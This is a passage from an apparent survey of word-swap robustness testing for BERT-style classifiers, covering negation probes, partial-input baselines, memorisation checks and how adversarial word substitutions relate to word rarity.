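| Random word ("Dinosaurs?") | 11.7 | 22.1 |
| Correct answer to a similar question ("Somalia?") | 44.7 | 48.3 |
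| One of BERT's own less probable answers ("Prussia?") | 99.5 | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 short neutral sentences | 98.4 | 41.2 |

The correct answer never changes here, so these errors are of the same kind as fickle examples. The third row shows a worst case, because Kassner and Schütze took the misleading words from the model's own predictions. The first row is closer to an ordinary swap with an unrelated word.

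These errors also show a risk in template tests. BERT tends to copy a word from the text into the blank, so if a tester replaces "great" with "terrible" and also uses both words as labels, the label may change only because BERT copied the new word. The replacement should therefore not be a label word.

### Larger samples and better controls

Ettinger's simple negation test used only 18 nouns. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) built two larger sets, with 770 and 750 pairs of sentences, and counted how often adding "not" changed the model's top prediction. For the smaller BERT, it changed the prediction in 16.7% of the original pairs and in 53.5% and 35.9% of the pairs in the new sets.

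A model can change its prediction and still be wrong. In Ettinger's results, the larger BERT's top prediction went from "bird" after "A robin is a" to "robin" after "A robin is not a". That change would count as sensitivity to negation under Shivagunde and colleagues' measure. An unchanged prediction can also be correct by accident. *Life after BERT* (2022) found that a related model predicted "vegetable" for both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a", which made the negated statement true.

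Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024), in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set*, designed a test in which the text itself can rule out a particular word. Before negation, one item reads "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___." They kept only items in which the model's top prediction repeated the verb, here "smoke". Negating only one sentence makes that verb impossible, while negating both makes it natural again. As a control, they added "very" before "happy", which should make no difference. The table shows the percentage of items in which each change stopped the model from repeating the verb.

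| Change | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT | Smaller RoBERTa | Larger RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence negated | 1.2 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 82.8 |
| Second sentence negated | 3.6 | 44.7 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Both negated | 1.5 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 43.5 |
| "Very" added | 25.5 | 42.9 | 23.3 | 26.0 |

For the larger BERT, the control word "very" had nearly the same effect as negation in the second sentence, so the model's response to that negation may have little to do with meaning. Only the larger RoBERTa responded much more to both single negations than to "very".

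Kletz and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the name in the second sentence. When both sentences named the same person, negating the first stopped the larger RoBERTa from repeating the verb in 64.1% of cases. When the second sentence named someone else, so that the first no longer ruled out the verb, this happened in only 1.9% or 10.8% of cases, depending on whether the two names had the same gender. This is good evidence that the model's predictions depended on who the sentence was about.

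### Whether the results carry over to fine-tuned models

A weakness in a pretrained model may disappear with fine-tuning. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences that described 200 subjects using ten pairs of opposite adjectives, with half the sentences negated. The model reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of new ones that followed from them. After fine-tuning to judge sentences true or false, it was right on 100% of new sentences. These sentences were far simpler than real text, and BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI still miss many reversals.

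The ranking of models may carry over to their fine-tuned versions better than the scores do. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* tested fine-tuned versions of the same four models on RTE pairs with added negation. The smaller BERT did worst, just behind the larger one, and the two RoBERTa models scored 58.7% and 84.7%. The models rank in the same order in the first row of Kletz and colleagues' table. On MNLI pairs, however, only 6.4 points separated the best model from the worst. Four models are also too few to show that one test predicts the other, especially as the larger RoBERTa is generally stronger.

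### How a swap moves the model's vectors

A tester can also compare the model's vectors before and after a swap instead of its predictions. In the replacement study by Periti and colleagues, verbs behaved differently from other words. In the first layer, replacing a verb with either a synonym or an antonym moved the vector about 0.9 times as far as the average random replacement, roughly as far as replacing a noun with a broader term. The ratio for verbs fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the last layers, as the surrounding words had more influence on the vector.

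The distance for random words stayed about the same through all layers, which Periti and colleagues take as a sign that context hardly affects a word that doesn't belong. But they divided each layer's distances by the average for another set of random replacements, so the calculation would produce a flat line near 1 anyway. They do report reaching the same conclusions with a different scale.

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, followed very small changes through BERT's 12 layers. They replaced a token with its nearest neighbour in the embedding space and, in each of 500 film reviews, tracked the five replacements that moved the input least. Most of these were punctuation marks and numbers. The distance between the original and altered reviews grew at every layer except the last. In a separate test, rare words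 produced larger shifts at the input than common ones, which is another reason to match replacements for rarity.

This study used nearest neighbours and a model already fine-tuned on film reviews, so it provides little evidence about distant replacements or about pretraining alone. It also does not report whether any labels changed. It does show why the choice of layer matters. For the word "ashamed" in one review, the closest vocabulary token to its vector was still "ashamed" in layer 9, but by layer 11 the five closest tokens were unrelated to shame.

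Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model on 508 books and found a direction in its vectors that separated male words from female ones with over 92% accuracy. They then swapped the subject in sentences such as "The man is a plumber" and "The woman is a plumber", which should clearly change how the sentence is understood, and checked whether the vector for the profession fell on the side that matched the subject's gender.

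It did so in 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype for the profession and 43.7% of those that went against it. When a woman had a stereotypically male job, the figure was 9% if the profession had no feminine ending and 83% if it had one.

Dutch itself may explain part of this result, because the form without an ending is historically male but now applies to everyone. The test also records only which side of the dividing line a vector is on. Changing "man" to "woman" could move "plumber" much closer to the female side without moving it across the line, just as a swap can lower a label's probability without changing the label.

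### What a shift says about a label

A classifier's label depends on the summary vector C and on the weights for each label. If a swap changes C by an amount δ, the gap between the scores for "positive" and "negative" changes by

δ · (w₊ − w₋)

where w₊ and w₋ are the two rows of weights. Suppose that C is (0.5, 2) and w₊ − w₋ is (1, 0). The gap is 0.5, so the label is positive. A shift of (0, 3) is large but leaves the gap at 0.5. A shift of (−0.6, 0) is much smaller but lowers the gap to −0.1, which makes the label negative.

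The size of a shift therefore doesn't determine whether the label changes, except that a shift of zero in C guarantees the same label. A small shift in the vector of a single word, such as "plumber", doesn't guarantee this, because C also draws on the other words. In the Dutch sentences, a classifier could still use the vector for "woman". For this reason, Klein and colleagues limit their conclusions to the model's representations.

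The weights w₊ and w₋ don't exist before fine-tuning, which will also change how the model computes C. The tester can instead use a template, replace w₊ and w₋ with the output vectors of the two label words, and measure the shift at the masked slot. This gives the exact change in the template's classification, but not the change in a later classifier's.

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, object more broadly that similarity between vectors is only a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses the information. They instead train the model briefly on one altered example, such as "A glam quacks" in place of "A duck quacks", and see which other sentences the change affects. In RoBERTa and ModernBERT, this separated two uses of the ending "-er", as in "teacher" and "taller". In untrained models, it found almost no such structure. The method shows which uses of a word a model treats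 alike, but it doesn't measure how a swap affects a label.

### Whether random replacement builds tolerance

BERT's pretraining replaces some words at random and trains the model to recover the originals, so it could plausibly teach the model to discount a word that doesn't fit. The closest evidence comes from *Revisiting Pre-trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the model MacBERT and compared four ways of altering the 15% of tokens that the model must predict. Each method left 10% of the selected tokens unchanged.

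| Method | Treatment of the other 90% |
|---|---|
| MacBERT | 80% similar words, 10% random words |
| Random replacement | 90% random words |
| Original BERT | 80% masks, 10% random words |
| Masks only | 90% masks |

On two Chinese reading-comprehension datasets, MacBERT's method of replacing words with similar ones gave the best results. Random replacement came second, ahead of both methods that used mask tokens. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch that the token creates between pretraining and fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues found that random replacement slightly hurt results on MNLI, so its benefit may depend on the task or the language. The type of replacement hardly mattered for classification, where removing similar-word replacement lowered the larger MacBERT's accuracy by only 0.2 points on Chinese sentiment and 0.1 on news topics.

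Cui and colleagues did not replace any words in the test data for these scores, so they did not measure whether a model trained on random words keeps its label more often after a swap, or whether that label is still correct. Such a model might make fewer fickle errors and more obstinate ones. MacBERT's method could encourage obstinate errors because it finds similar words with word vectors, which often place opposites close together. "Cold" may therefore sometimes have replaced "hot" during training, and the model may have learned to recover "hot" from the context.

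To find out, researchers would need to pretrain models that differ only in how they replace words, fine-tune each one several times on the same labelled texts, and then test them all on the same antonym and control swaps.

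## Does an unchanged label come from the rest of the text?

Suppose readers agree that replacing "gripping" with "tedious" has made a review negative, but a classifier still labels it positive. The model may have based its label on the other words, which the swap leaves in place. It may also have a default label for odd text, or have memorized this review in training. The unchanged label alone therefore doesn't show that the model failed to detect the change in meaning.

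The table lists five possible causes, each with an observation that would help separate it from the others. Several can apply to the same text.

| Cause of the unchanged label | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Other words carry the same evidence | Removing either the key token or the other evidence leaves the label alone, but removing both changes it |
| The dataset has a cue that the swap leaves intact | Removing the cue changes the label, although readers see no reason in it for the label |
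| The model favours one answer on odd text | That answer becomes more common across texts with different true labels |
| The model memorised the text | The label is stable on texts from the training data but not on new texts of the same style |
| The model ignores the key token | The probabilities barely move whatever word fills the slot, even in a short text with no other evidence |

### Other words with the same evidence

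Film reviews often contain several words that support the same label. In *Double Trouble* (2021), Pham, Bui and colleagues note that human annotators marked 37% of the tokens as important in sentences from the collection that SST-2 is based on. They also found that deleting a single word barely changed the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT classifiers.

A tester can look for redundancy by removing words in pairs. In an invented example, a review contains both "gripping" and "absorbing", and the probability of "positive" is 0.99. It falls to 0.97 without "gripping", to 0.96 without "absorbing" and to 0.40 without either. The separate effects add up to 0.05, but the joint effect is 0.59, because either word alone is enough to keep the probability high. Measures that compare joint and separate effects in this way are called interaction indices. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) audited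 classifiers, including models built on ModernBERT, and found that these indices can detect redundant evidence even when a provider rounds every probability to two decimals.

An unchanged label can be wrong even when other words in the text support it. If a review praises the film in three places besides the replaced word, readers may still call it positive, and the model is right to keep that label. If they call it negative, the model gave the other words too much weight.

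### Early tests that removed whole classes of words

The best evidence on what the rest of a text contributes comes from experiments that remove words instead of replacing them. These experiments measure how much usable evidence remains, but not how a model weighs that evidence against a replacement such as "tedious" that supports the opposite label.

In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on ordinary MNLI pairs and tested it on pairs with one class of words removed. Accuracy fell from 83.7% to 69.8% without nouns and to 74.0% without verbs. Many of the pairs that BERT still labelled correctly were close to nonsense. For example, it correctly labelled "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a" as a contradiction.

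Removing adverbs lowered accuracy to 72.4%, almost as much as removing nouns, although the test set had fewer than a quarter as many adverbs as nouns. Tagging programs usually class "not" and "never" as adverbs, so lost negations may explain much of this. When only nouns and verbs remained, accuracy fell to 52.9%.

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) ran similar tests in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, using RoBERTa on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. When they removed the nouns from the film-review sentences in SST-2, accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 87.3%. A sentiment word list still gave the correct polarity for 383 of the 761 altered sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly, which suggests that ordinary redundancy explains about half of its success. When they removed adjectives as well, the list gave the correct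 polarity for only 125 of the 672 sentences that RoBERTa labelled correctly. RoBERTa must have used other evidence, legitimate or not, in most of those sentences.

RoBERTa might also have been able to fill the gaps, since pretraining had taught it to predict masked words. On a set of paraphrase pairs, it correctly predicted 34.1% of masked nouns and 66.4% of masked verbs when the rest of the sentence was intact. These rates fell to 14.7% and 31.1% when the other words of the same class were missing too. A swap test leaves the rest of the text intact, so the model may often be able to infer the original word from context. If "tedious" replaces "gripping", a model that partly recovers "gripping" from the context might give less weight to "tedious".

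### Memorisation or cues?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis returned to these experiments in November 2026 with fine-tuned encoders and eight large text generators. They asked whether models do well on altered texts because they have memorised them or because the dataset contains cues that remain after the alteration. They mainly compared MNLI with ANLI, which has fewer simple cues because its writers tried to fool strong models.

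The table shows retention, the percentage of a model's lead over chance that remains after removing all nouns. The ANLI column shows the average over ANLI's three parts, called rounds.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
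| Grok 4.7, reasons before answering | 43 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |

In the first row, the MNLI figure comes from the smaller RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI and the ANLI figure from a larger RoBERTa trained on four datasets, so the gap could be due to the models rather than the datasets. Each of the other rows uses one model for both datasets, so a difference between models can't explain a gap there. The gap appears in all of these rows except Grok's, where it is small and based on only 400 items per task.

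Retention is also unstable when a model's original accuracy is close to chance, as RoBERTa's was on the later ANLI rounds. But on the first round, RoBERTa started 40 points above chance, and its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 46.5%, a retention of about a third. Small margins above chance therefore don't fully explain the contrast with MNLI.

BERT behaved much like RoBERTa on MNLI. Its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 70.2%, keeping about 73% of its lead over chance. The study also covers ModernBERT, but on smaller tasks. On RTE, ModernBERT's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 48.9%, but its initial lead over chance was too small for the loss to mean much.

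### A preference for one answer

Some of the apparent information loss is a drift towards one answer. Centring raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retention on MNLI from 22% to 49%, so about a third of its apparent loss came from preferring one answer. On RTE, the model gave the same answer to 93% of items without nouns, compared with 59% of intact items. Muse Glimmer gave one answer to between 96% and 99% of the altered items in three datasets.

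Such a preference makes a model look less robust than it is in a removal test, but can make it look more robust than it is in a swap test that counts unchanged labels. For example, the hypothetical model described earlier reached 80% agreement by labeling every meaningless review "positive". Reporting the flip rate separately for each original label would reveal the preference.

Fine-tuned encoders can have the same problem. In the 2022 study, a RoBERTa model trained on RTE without nouns scored 47.3%, the same as the share of entailment items in the test data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suspect it gave every item the same label, since their own three runs averaged 62.9%. They did not centre the encoders' scores, so the 72% for RoBERTa may slightly understate or overstate how much information it could still use.

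### Checks for memorisation

If memorisation explained the results, models should be most robust on the texts they had seen. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked in three ways for signs that models had seen the texts.

They first asked Qwen3.8-27B to restore a masked word in each item. It recovered the exact word in up to 70% of sentence pairs, but mostly by copying it from the other sentence. When they masked only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it recovered 29% on MNLI and 27% to 34% on the three ANLI rounds, so the masked words were about as recoverable on MNLI as on ANLI.

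The second check measured the probability a model gives to the least expected tokens in a text. This probability tends to be higher for familiar text. For the larger OLMo model, the first two ANLI rounds looked the most familiar.

In the third check, the researchers found the reason by searching OLMo's public pretraining data for exact 13-token matches. They found 72% and 71% of the first sentences from those two rounds, which come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of those from MNLI. The second sentences, which the datasets' writers had produced, rarely appeared. The models had therefore seen more of ANLI's source text than of MNLI's, yet they were less robust on ANLI.

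They then compared items whose first sentence turned up in the search with items whose first sentence did not. Across 80 comparisons, the average difference was −0.8 points. Seven of the 95% intervals excluded zero, some above it and some below, and about four would do so by chance alone.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge gaps in these checks. They searched the data for OLMo 2, not OLMo 3, and sampled only two runs per sentence. Their search would also have missed paraphrased or reformatted copies. For the other models, they had only indirect evidence.

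Magar and Schwartz (2022) tested BERT more directly in *Data Contamination*. They pretrained it on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled test items, fine-tuned it, and compared its accuracy on test items it had and hadn't seen. With 200 copies of each item and a small amount of Wikipedia text, BERT was almost 40 points more accurate on the items it had seen. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, the gap was under one point, although the pretrained model still filled in the labels 15 points more accurately for seen items. A fine-tuned classifier therefore may not use the labels it memorised in pretraining. Ordinary pretraining data would rarely contain hundreds of labelled copies of a test item, so this cause seems less likely for BERT than the others, though still possible.

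### Labels predictable from half the input

MNLI contains cues to its labels because crowd workers read one sentence, the premise, and wrote a second, the hypothesis, to fit a given label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes crowd workers' habits in writing SNLI, an older dataset made in much the same way. For the premise that a woman is selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she is "not" taking money for them. A classifier can learn to associate "not" with contradiction and ignore the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that an interesting inference task should depend on both sentences. A model trained on hypotheses alone is one kind of partial-input baseline, a classifier that receives only part of each input.

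Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 54.3% on MNLI and 42.0% to 43.1% on the ANLI rounds, against a chance level of 33.3%. They called the items it classified correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". If cues in the hypothesis keep accuracy high, removing the nouns should reduce accuracy less on easy items. For the larger OLMo model, accuracy fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones when the nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the whole premise was removed. The smaller OLMo model and Qwen showed the same pattern.

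The pattern reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed function words, including negations such as "no". Accuracy then fell 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. This fits the idea that the cues lie in function words, but the reversal is weaker than it looks, because the larger OLMo model started out 6.2 points more accurate on easy items and would still be slightly more accurate on them after losing 4.4 points more. The alteration also removed adjectives and adverbs other than negations, so it did not isolate the effect of function words.

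The other five generators did not show a consistent advantage for easy items on MNLI. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on easy items without nouns. The researchers do not establish why, but they note that those models may use cues their simple classifier misses, such as words shared by the two sentences. They also cannot rule out memorisation for models with secret training data.

### Items no model had seen

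To better separate the effects of cues from those of memory, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items. Most premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not being tested wrote hypotheses in two styles, one following MNLI's instructions and examples and the other avoiding known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only items on which every volunteer's label matched the intended one. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 written to avoid known cues, and 52 pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

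The hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the others, so the sets differed as planned. The generators' retention also differed between the two sets, although no model could have memorised either one.

| Words left in the text | MNLI-style items | Items without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| All except nouns (eight models) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs (seven models) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

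Every model followed the pattern in both rows. This reversal is more convincing than the one on MNLI because the models began at 93% or higher on both sets. But some gaps are small. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 53% and 49% without nouns, a difference that could easily be chance with so few items.

Memorisation therefore isn't necessary for this kind of robustness, and cues contribute to it. But cues in the hypothesis seem to explain only part of the gap between MNLI and ANLI. Even on items without the known cues, the models kept at least 37% of their lead, whereas most kept 14% to 29% on ANLI. The new items were much easier than ANLI, and the remaining words may have supplied legitimate evidence or cues nobody had thought to remove.

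The researchers also note that most items received a label from only one volunteer, and that none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The hypotheses without cues were longer. All the experiments were in English and used one prompt per task. The researchers ran the hosted models on samples of at most 2,000 MNLI items. They did not test RoBERTa, BERT or ModernBERT on the new items, so the evidence for masked language models is still indirect.

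### When the model already knows the answer

A text can also be unnecessary because the model has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies evidence passages. They altered the passages and left the questions intact. A simple classifier given only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so the questions had no obvious cues to the answers.

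The metric was AUC, the chance that a random "yes" item gets a higher score for "yes" than a random "no" item. Without any evidence, five generators kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over chance, compared with 26% to 51% on MNLI with only the hypothesis. When the evidence was reduced to its nouns and verbs, they kept 83% to 96%. The most likely explanation is that the models learned biomedical knowledge in pretraining.

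When the label is a matter of fact, a model may keep it after a swap because of what it learned in training. For example, if a tester replaces "prevents" with "causes" in a passage about a well-known vaccine, the model may give the same answer because it already knows what the vaccine does. Using passages about invented drugs or people would avoid this problem.

### Does the model use the cue?

A successful partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains a cue, but a model trained on full texts may not rely on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with RoBERTa. They chose SNLI items that simple models could classify from cues, kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the true label changed. RoBERTa scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42%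 on pairs that went from neutral to entailment. It used the premise in most cases, even though a hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 70% on the ordinary test.

Reliance on the hypothesis looks more serious on MNLI. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction and replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset. The new pair should be neutral, and all 50 MNLI pairs they checked by hand were. On MNLI, the smaller and larger BERT changed their label in 74.6% and 64.3% of cases, and the two sizes of RoBERTa in 73.4% and 69.8%. On RTE, all four models changed their label in at least 99.8% of cases.

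In roughly a quarter to a third of the MNLI cases, the label stayed the same even without the original premise. Swapping one word in the premise of such a pair would probably not change the label either, whatever the new word meant. Labels in the other pairs may also stay the same for reasons unrelated to the new word's meaning. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model can pass their test by checking whether the sentences share words, and a single swap leaves most shared words in place.

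Models trained on full inputs may use the whole input even when a model that sees only part of it does well. On SQuAD2.0, a partial-input model did very well, but BERT and RoBERTa models trained on full inputs still changed their answers about 98% of the time.

A baseline's low accuracy also doesn't prove that a dataset is clean. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only BERT one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the items that had seemed hard. In one of these items, the extra word was "camera" and the hypothesis was that a boy is crying. A reader wouldn't infer a contradiction from that, but the model could, because people in SNLI's captions often smile at cameras.

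### Four checks for a swap study

For single texts such as reviews, the tester can train a partial-input baseline, which is a new classifier trained on reviews with the key token removed. A high score means that the other words predict the label. The tester can then show the same incomplete reviews to readers to find out whether those words are evidence or cues. The text is redundant if readers also get the labels right, but if only the classifier does, it has probably found a cue. The tester should then compare obstinate rates on the reviews that the baseline gets right and wrong. A higher rate on the first group suggests that the main model uses the same information, though editing only the cue would give better evidence. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this kind of edit when testing models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, moving a cue while leaving the error in place.

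The tester runs the main model on the text with the key token, "gripping", masked. If the label stays positive, the remaining words are enough for this model to assign it. This does not show that the model ignores "gripping", since the label would also stay positive if the word were merely redundant.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) uses two measures to distinguish irrelevant words from redundant ones. A word's necessity is how likely the label is to change when another word that fits the context replaces it. Its sufficiency is how likely the word is to produce the label when added to a text. The name "Titanic" in a film review has neither. The word "gripping" has high sufficiency, but its necessity is low if the rest of the review is clearly positive. Replacing either word is unlikely to change the label, so the tester must also measure sufficiency to tell them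 apart.

Masks can confuse a fine-tuned model that has rarely seen them, so *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) includes them in fine-tuning. Testers can also replace the word with one that BERT suggests. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) found the same overall trends with masks and with generated words in a hate-speech classifier. But Pham and colleagues show that BERT often restores the original word. It gave "stepping" a probability of 97.9% in "a good stepping stone", so the text would usually stay the same and the word would appear unimportant to any classifier. Testers who use BERT's suggestions should exclude the original word.

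The tester gives the model the key word alone, first "gripping" and then "tedious". One-word inputs are unusual, but less so for a model fine-tuned on SST-2, whose training data include short phrases. The tester should also try several neutral words to learn which label the model gives by default. This check does not suit natural language inference, which requires judging the relation between two texts.

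The results are most useful together. The table applies when the model labels "gripping" on its own as positive, readers call the swapped review negative, and the model still calls that review positive.

| Label with the key token masked | Label for "tedious" alone | Likeliest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | The model recognises the new word, but the rest of the text outweighs it |
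| Positive | Positive | The model doesn't recognise the new word as negative, or it answers "positive" by default |
| Negative | Positive | The model needs a word in this slot but treats "tedious" like "gripping" |
| Negative | Negative | The model recognises the new word alone but misreads it in this sentence |

Only the last two rows give good evidence that the model misread the new word, because in those rows the rest of the text was not enough to produce the old label. The model may still be wrong about the review in the first row, but that mistake would come from how it combines the evidence.

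To check for memorisation, the tester writes new texts in the style of the old ones and makes the same kinds of swap. If the obstinate rate is about the same on both sets, memorisation is an unlikely explanation. If it is clearly lower on the new texts, memorisation is possible, but so is a difference in difficulty or cues. Running the partial-input baseline on both sets helps to tell these explanations apart. This baseline is especially important when a language model writes the new texts, because *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that such texts also contain cues that a hypothesis-only classifier can exploit.

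The old texts should not come from the fine-tuning data either. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found that the training texts a model memorises most tend to be atypical, and that the most memorised parts tend to be features that usually go with a different label. For example, a model that memorised a positive review containing "tedious" could keep labelling it positive after almost any swap.

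## Does a changed label reflect meaning or unfamiliar input?

Suppose a tester replaces "gripping" with "soporific", readers agree that the review is now negative, and the classifier changes its label to negative. The new label is correct, but the model may not have used the meaning of "soporific", which is rare, may split into several tokens, and may never have appeared in the fine-tuning data. The label was correct only by chance if replacing "gripping" with "enthralling" would also have turned it negative.

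The same doubt applies when the prediction changes but the true label does not. The model may have processed the new word's meaning incorrectly, or its predictions may be erratic on any text unlike its fine-tuning data.

### Rarer words

Programs that swap words usually insert rarer ones. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, ran four attacks on RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews and counted how often each old and new word occurred in the training data. Two were baselines that replace random words with WordNet synonyms. One picks the synonym at random, and the other picks the synonym that does the most damage to the prediction. The other two were PWWS and a genetic search, which refines a population of altered texts step by step.

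The table gives the frequency gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average log frequencies divided by their standard deviation. A value of 0.8 counts as large. The figures in brackets exclude new words that never occurred in the training data. Before the attacks, accuracy was 93.4% on IMDb, a set of full-length reviews, and 94.9% on SST-2.

| Attack | Gap, IMDb | Accuracy after attack, IMDb | Gap, SST-2 | Accuracy after attack, SST-2 |
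|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random synonym | 1.6 (1.3) | 87.3% | 1.4 (0.6) | 87.2% |
| Most damaging synonym | 1.5 (1.3) | 41.5% | 1.3 (0.6) | 68.9% |
| Genetic search | 1.3 (1.2) | 47.7% | 1.2 (0.4) | 40.8% |
| PWWS | 1.0 (0.9) | 41.0% | 0.9 (0.4) | 57.4% |

The replacement words were rarer than the originals in every comparison, and the overall frequency gaps were all large. Rarity alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, however. Random synonyms produced the widest gaps but lowered accuracy by only 6 to 8 points. Choosing the most damaging synonym instead left the gap almost unchanged and cut accuracy on IMDb to less than half its original level. The gap probably comes mostly from the synonym lists, since most words in ordinary text are common and a random synonym of a common word is usually rarer.

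Mozes and colleagues used the pattern to build a defence that replaces rare words with more common ones of similar meaning. On IMDb reviews attacked with PWWS, it raised accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%. In one example, PWWS changed a "smart sweet" comedy to an "impertinent odoriferous" one, and RoBERTa's label changed to negative. The defence restored "smart" and "sweet", and the label returned to positive. This doesn't show that rarity caused the error, because "impertinent" is a criticism and the defence restored the original meaning as well as the more common words. The researchers also limited the attacks to replacements about as frequent as the original words. This made the attacks much weaker, but it also left them fewer words to choose from.

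People can change a model's label without using rare words. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) analysed word swaps that 43 crowd workers made in IMDb reviews to fool RoBERTa. They kept only altered reviews that other workers judged to have the same sentiment as before. The frequency gap between the original words and their substitutes was 0.2 for human swaps and 0.5 to 0.8 for four automated attacks. By average log frequency, the human substitutes were about 1.8 times rarer than the words they replaced, and TextFooler's were about 12 times rarer. Successful and unsuccessful attempts had similar gaps. A label can therefore change without a drop in word frequency, though a drop may still contribute to some changes.

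A better test would vary how rare the words are and hold the rest of the task fixed. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) did this for 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, such as "this book" against "these book", using nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. It measured frequency on the Zipf scale, where one point is a tenfold difference and 3 means about once per million words. From the most common band to the rarest, the probability of the sentences fell steadily, but the share of pairs in which a model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

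These models were text generators judging grammar, so the result may not carry over to BERT-type classifiers. The larger losses came when the answer depended on a fact about one word, such as whether a noun refers to a man or a woman. The label of a review with a swapped word also depends on such a fact, the new word's polarity, so the word's rarity could matter more there.

### Odd word pairs and words from another class

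Matching the frequency of single words isn't enough to rule out unfamiliar input. In *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an attack replaces "impressed" with "stunning" in a review's claim that small children will be "impressed by this tired retread". "Stunning" is the more common word in the training data, with 22 occurrences against 6, but the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by" never occur there. The swap also breaks the grammar.

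Lu and colleagues ran six attacks on three types of classifier, including BERT. Average word frequency fell in about 91% of the altered texts, and the average frequency of word pairs fell in about 94%. They then swapped words at random, without searching for damaging ones. Predictions were less accurate when the swaps lowered the frequency than when they raised it. This is more direct evidence that unfamiliar wording matters, although the rarer words may also have changed the meaning more.

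A tester should compare how often each candidate replacement occurs next to the neighbouring words in the sentence, preferably in a large collection of text. Most acceptable word pairs never occur in a small fine-tuning set, so a count of zero there means little. Pair counts will also catch some grammatical errors, but a person still needs to read the sentences.

The new word may also be typical of texts with another label, as Hauser and colleagues found for many words that attacks insert. One way to measure this is

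a(w) = log( share of words in positive texts that are w / share of words in negative texts that are w )

Suppose "sequel" makes up 20 of every 100,000 words in positive reviews and 60 in negative ones. Then a is log(1/3), or about −1.1. Replacing "film" with "sequel" might turn a prediction negative even though the review contains no new criticism.

For neutral words, the tester can choose a control swap with a similar association with the label. This doesn't work for "tedious", which is common in negative reviews largely because of what it means, so a control with the same association would probably be negative too. The tester can run a separate test with words like "sequel", which readers consider neutral but are as typical of negative reviews as "tedious". If these words change the label about as often as "tedious" does, the model may be responding to the association and not to the criticism.

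### The same word in different pieces

Splitting a word into different tokens changes a model's input without changing any letters. For example, a tokenizer might normally keep "revolution" whole, although its vocabulary also allows "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on questions about the letters in words, using the normal splits. Its accuracy was 94.0% on normally split questions and 29.8 points lower on randomly split ones. Fine-tuning on varied splits reduced the drop to at most 11.7 points, and to zero in some settings, while accuracy on normal splits stayed about the same.

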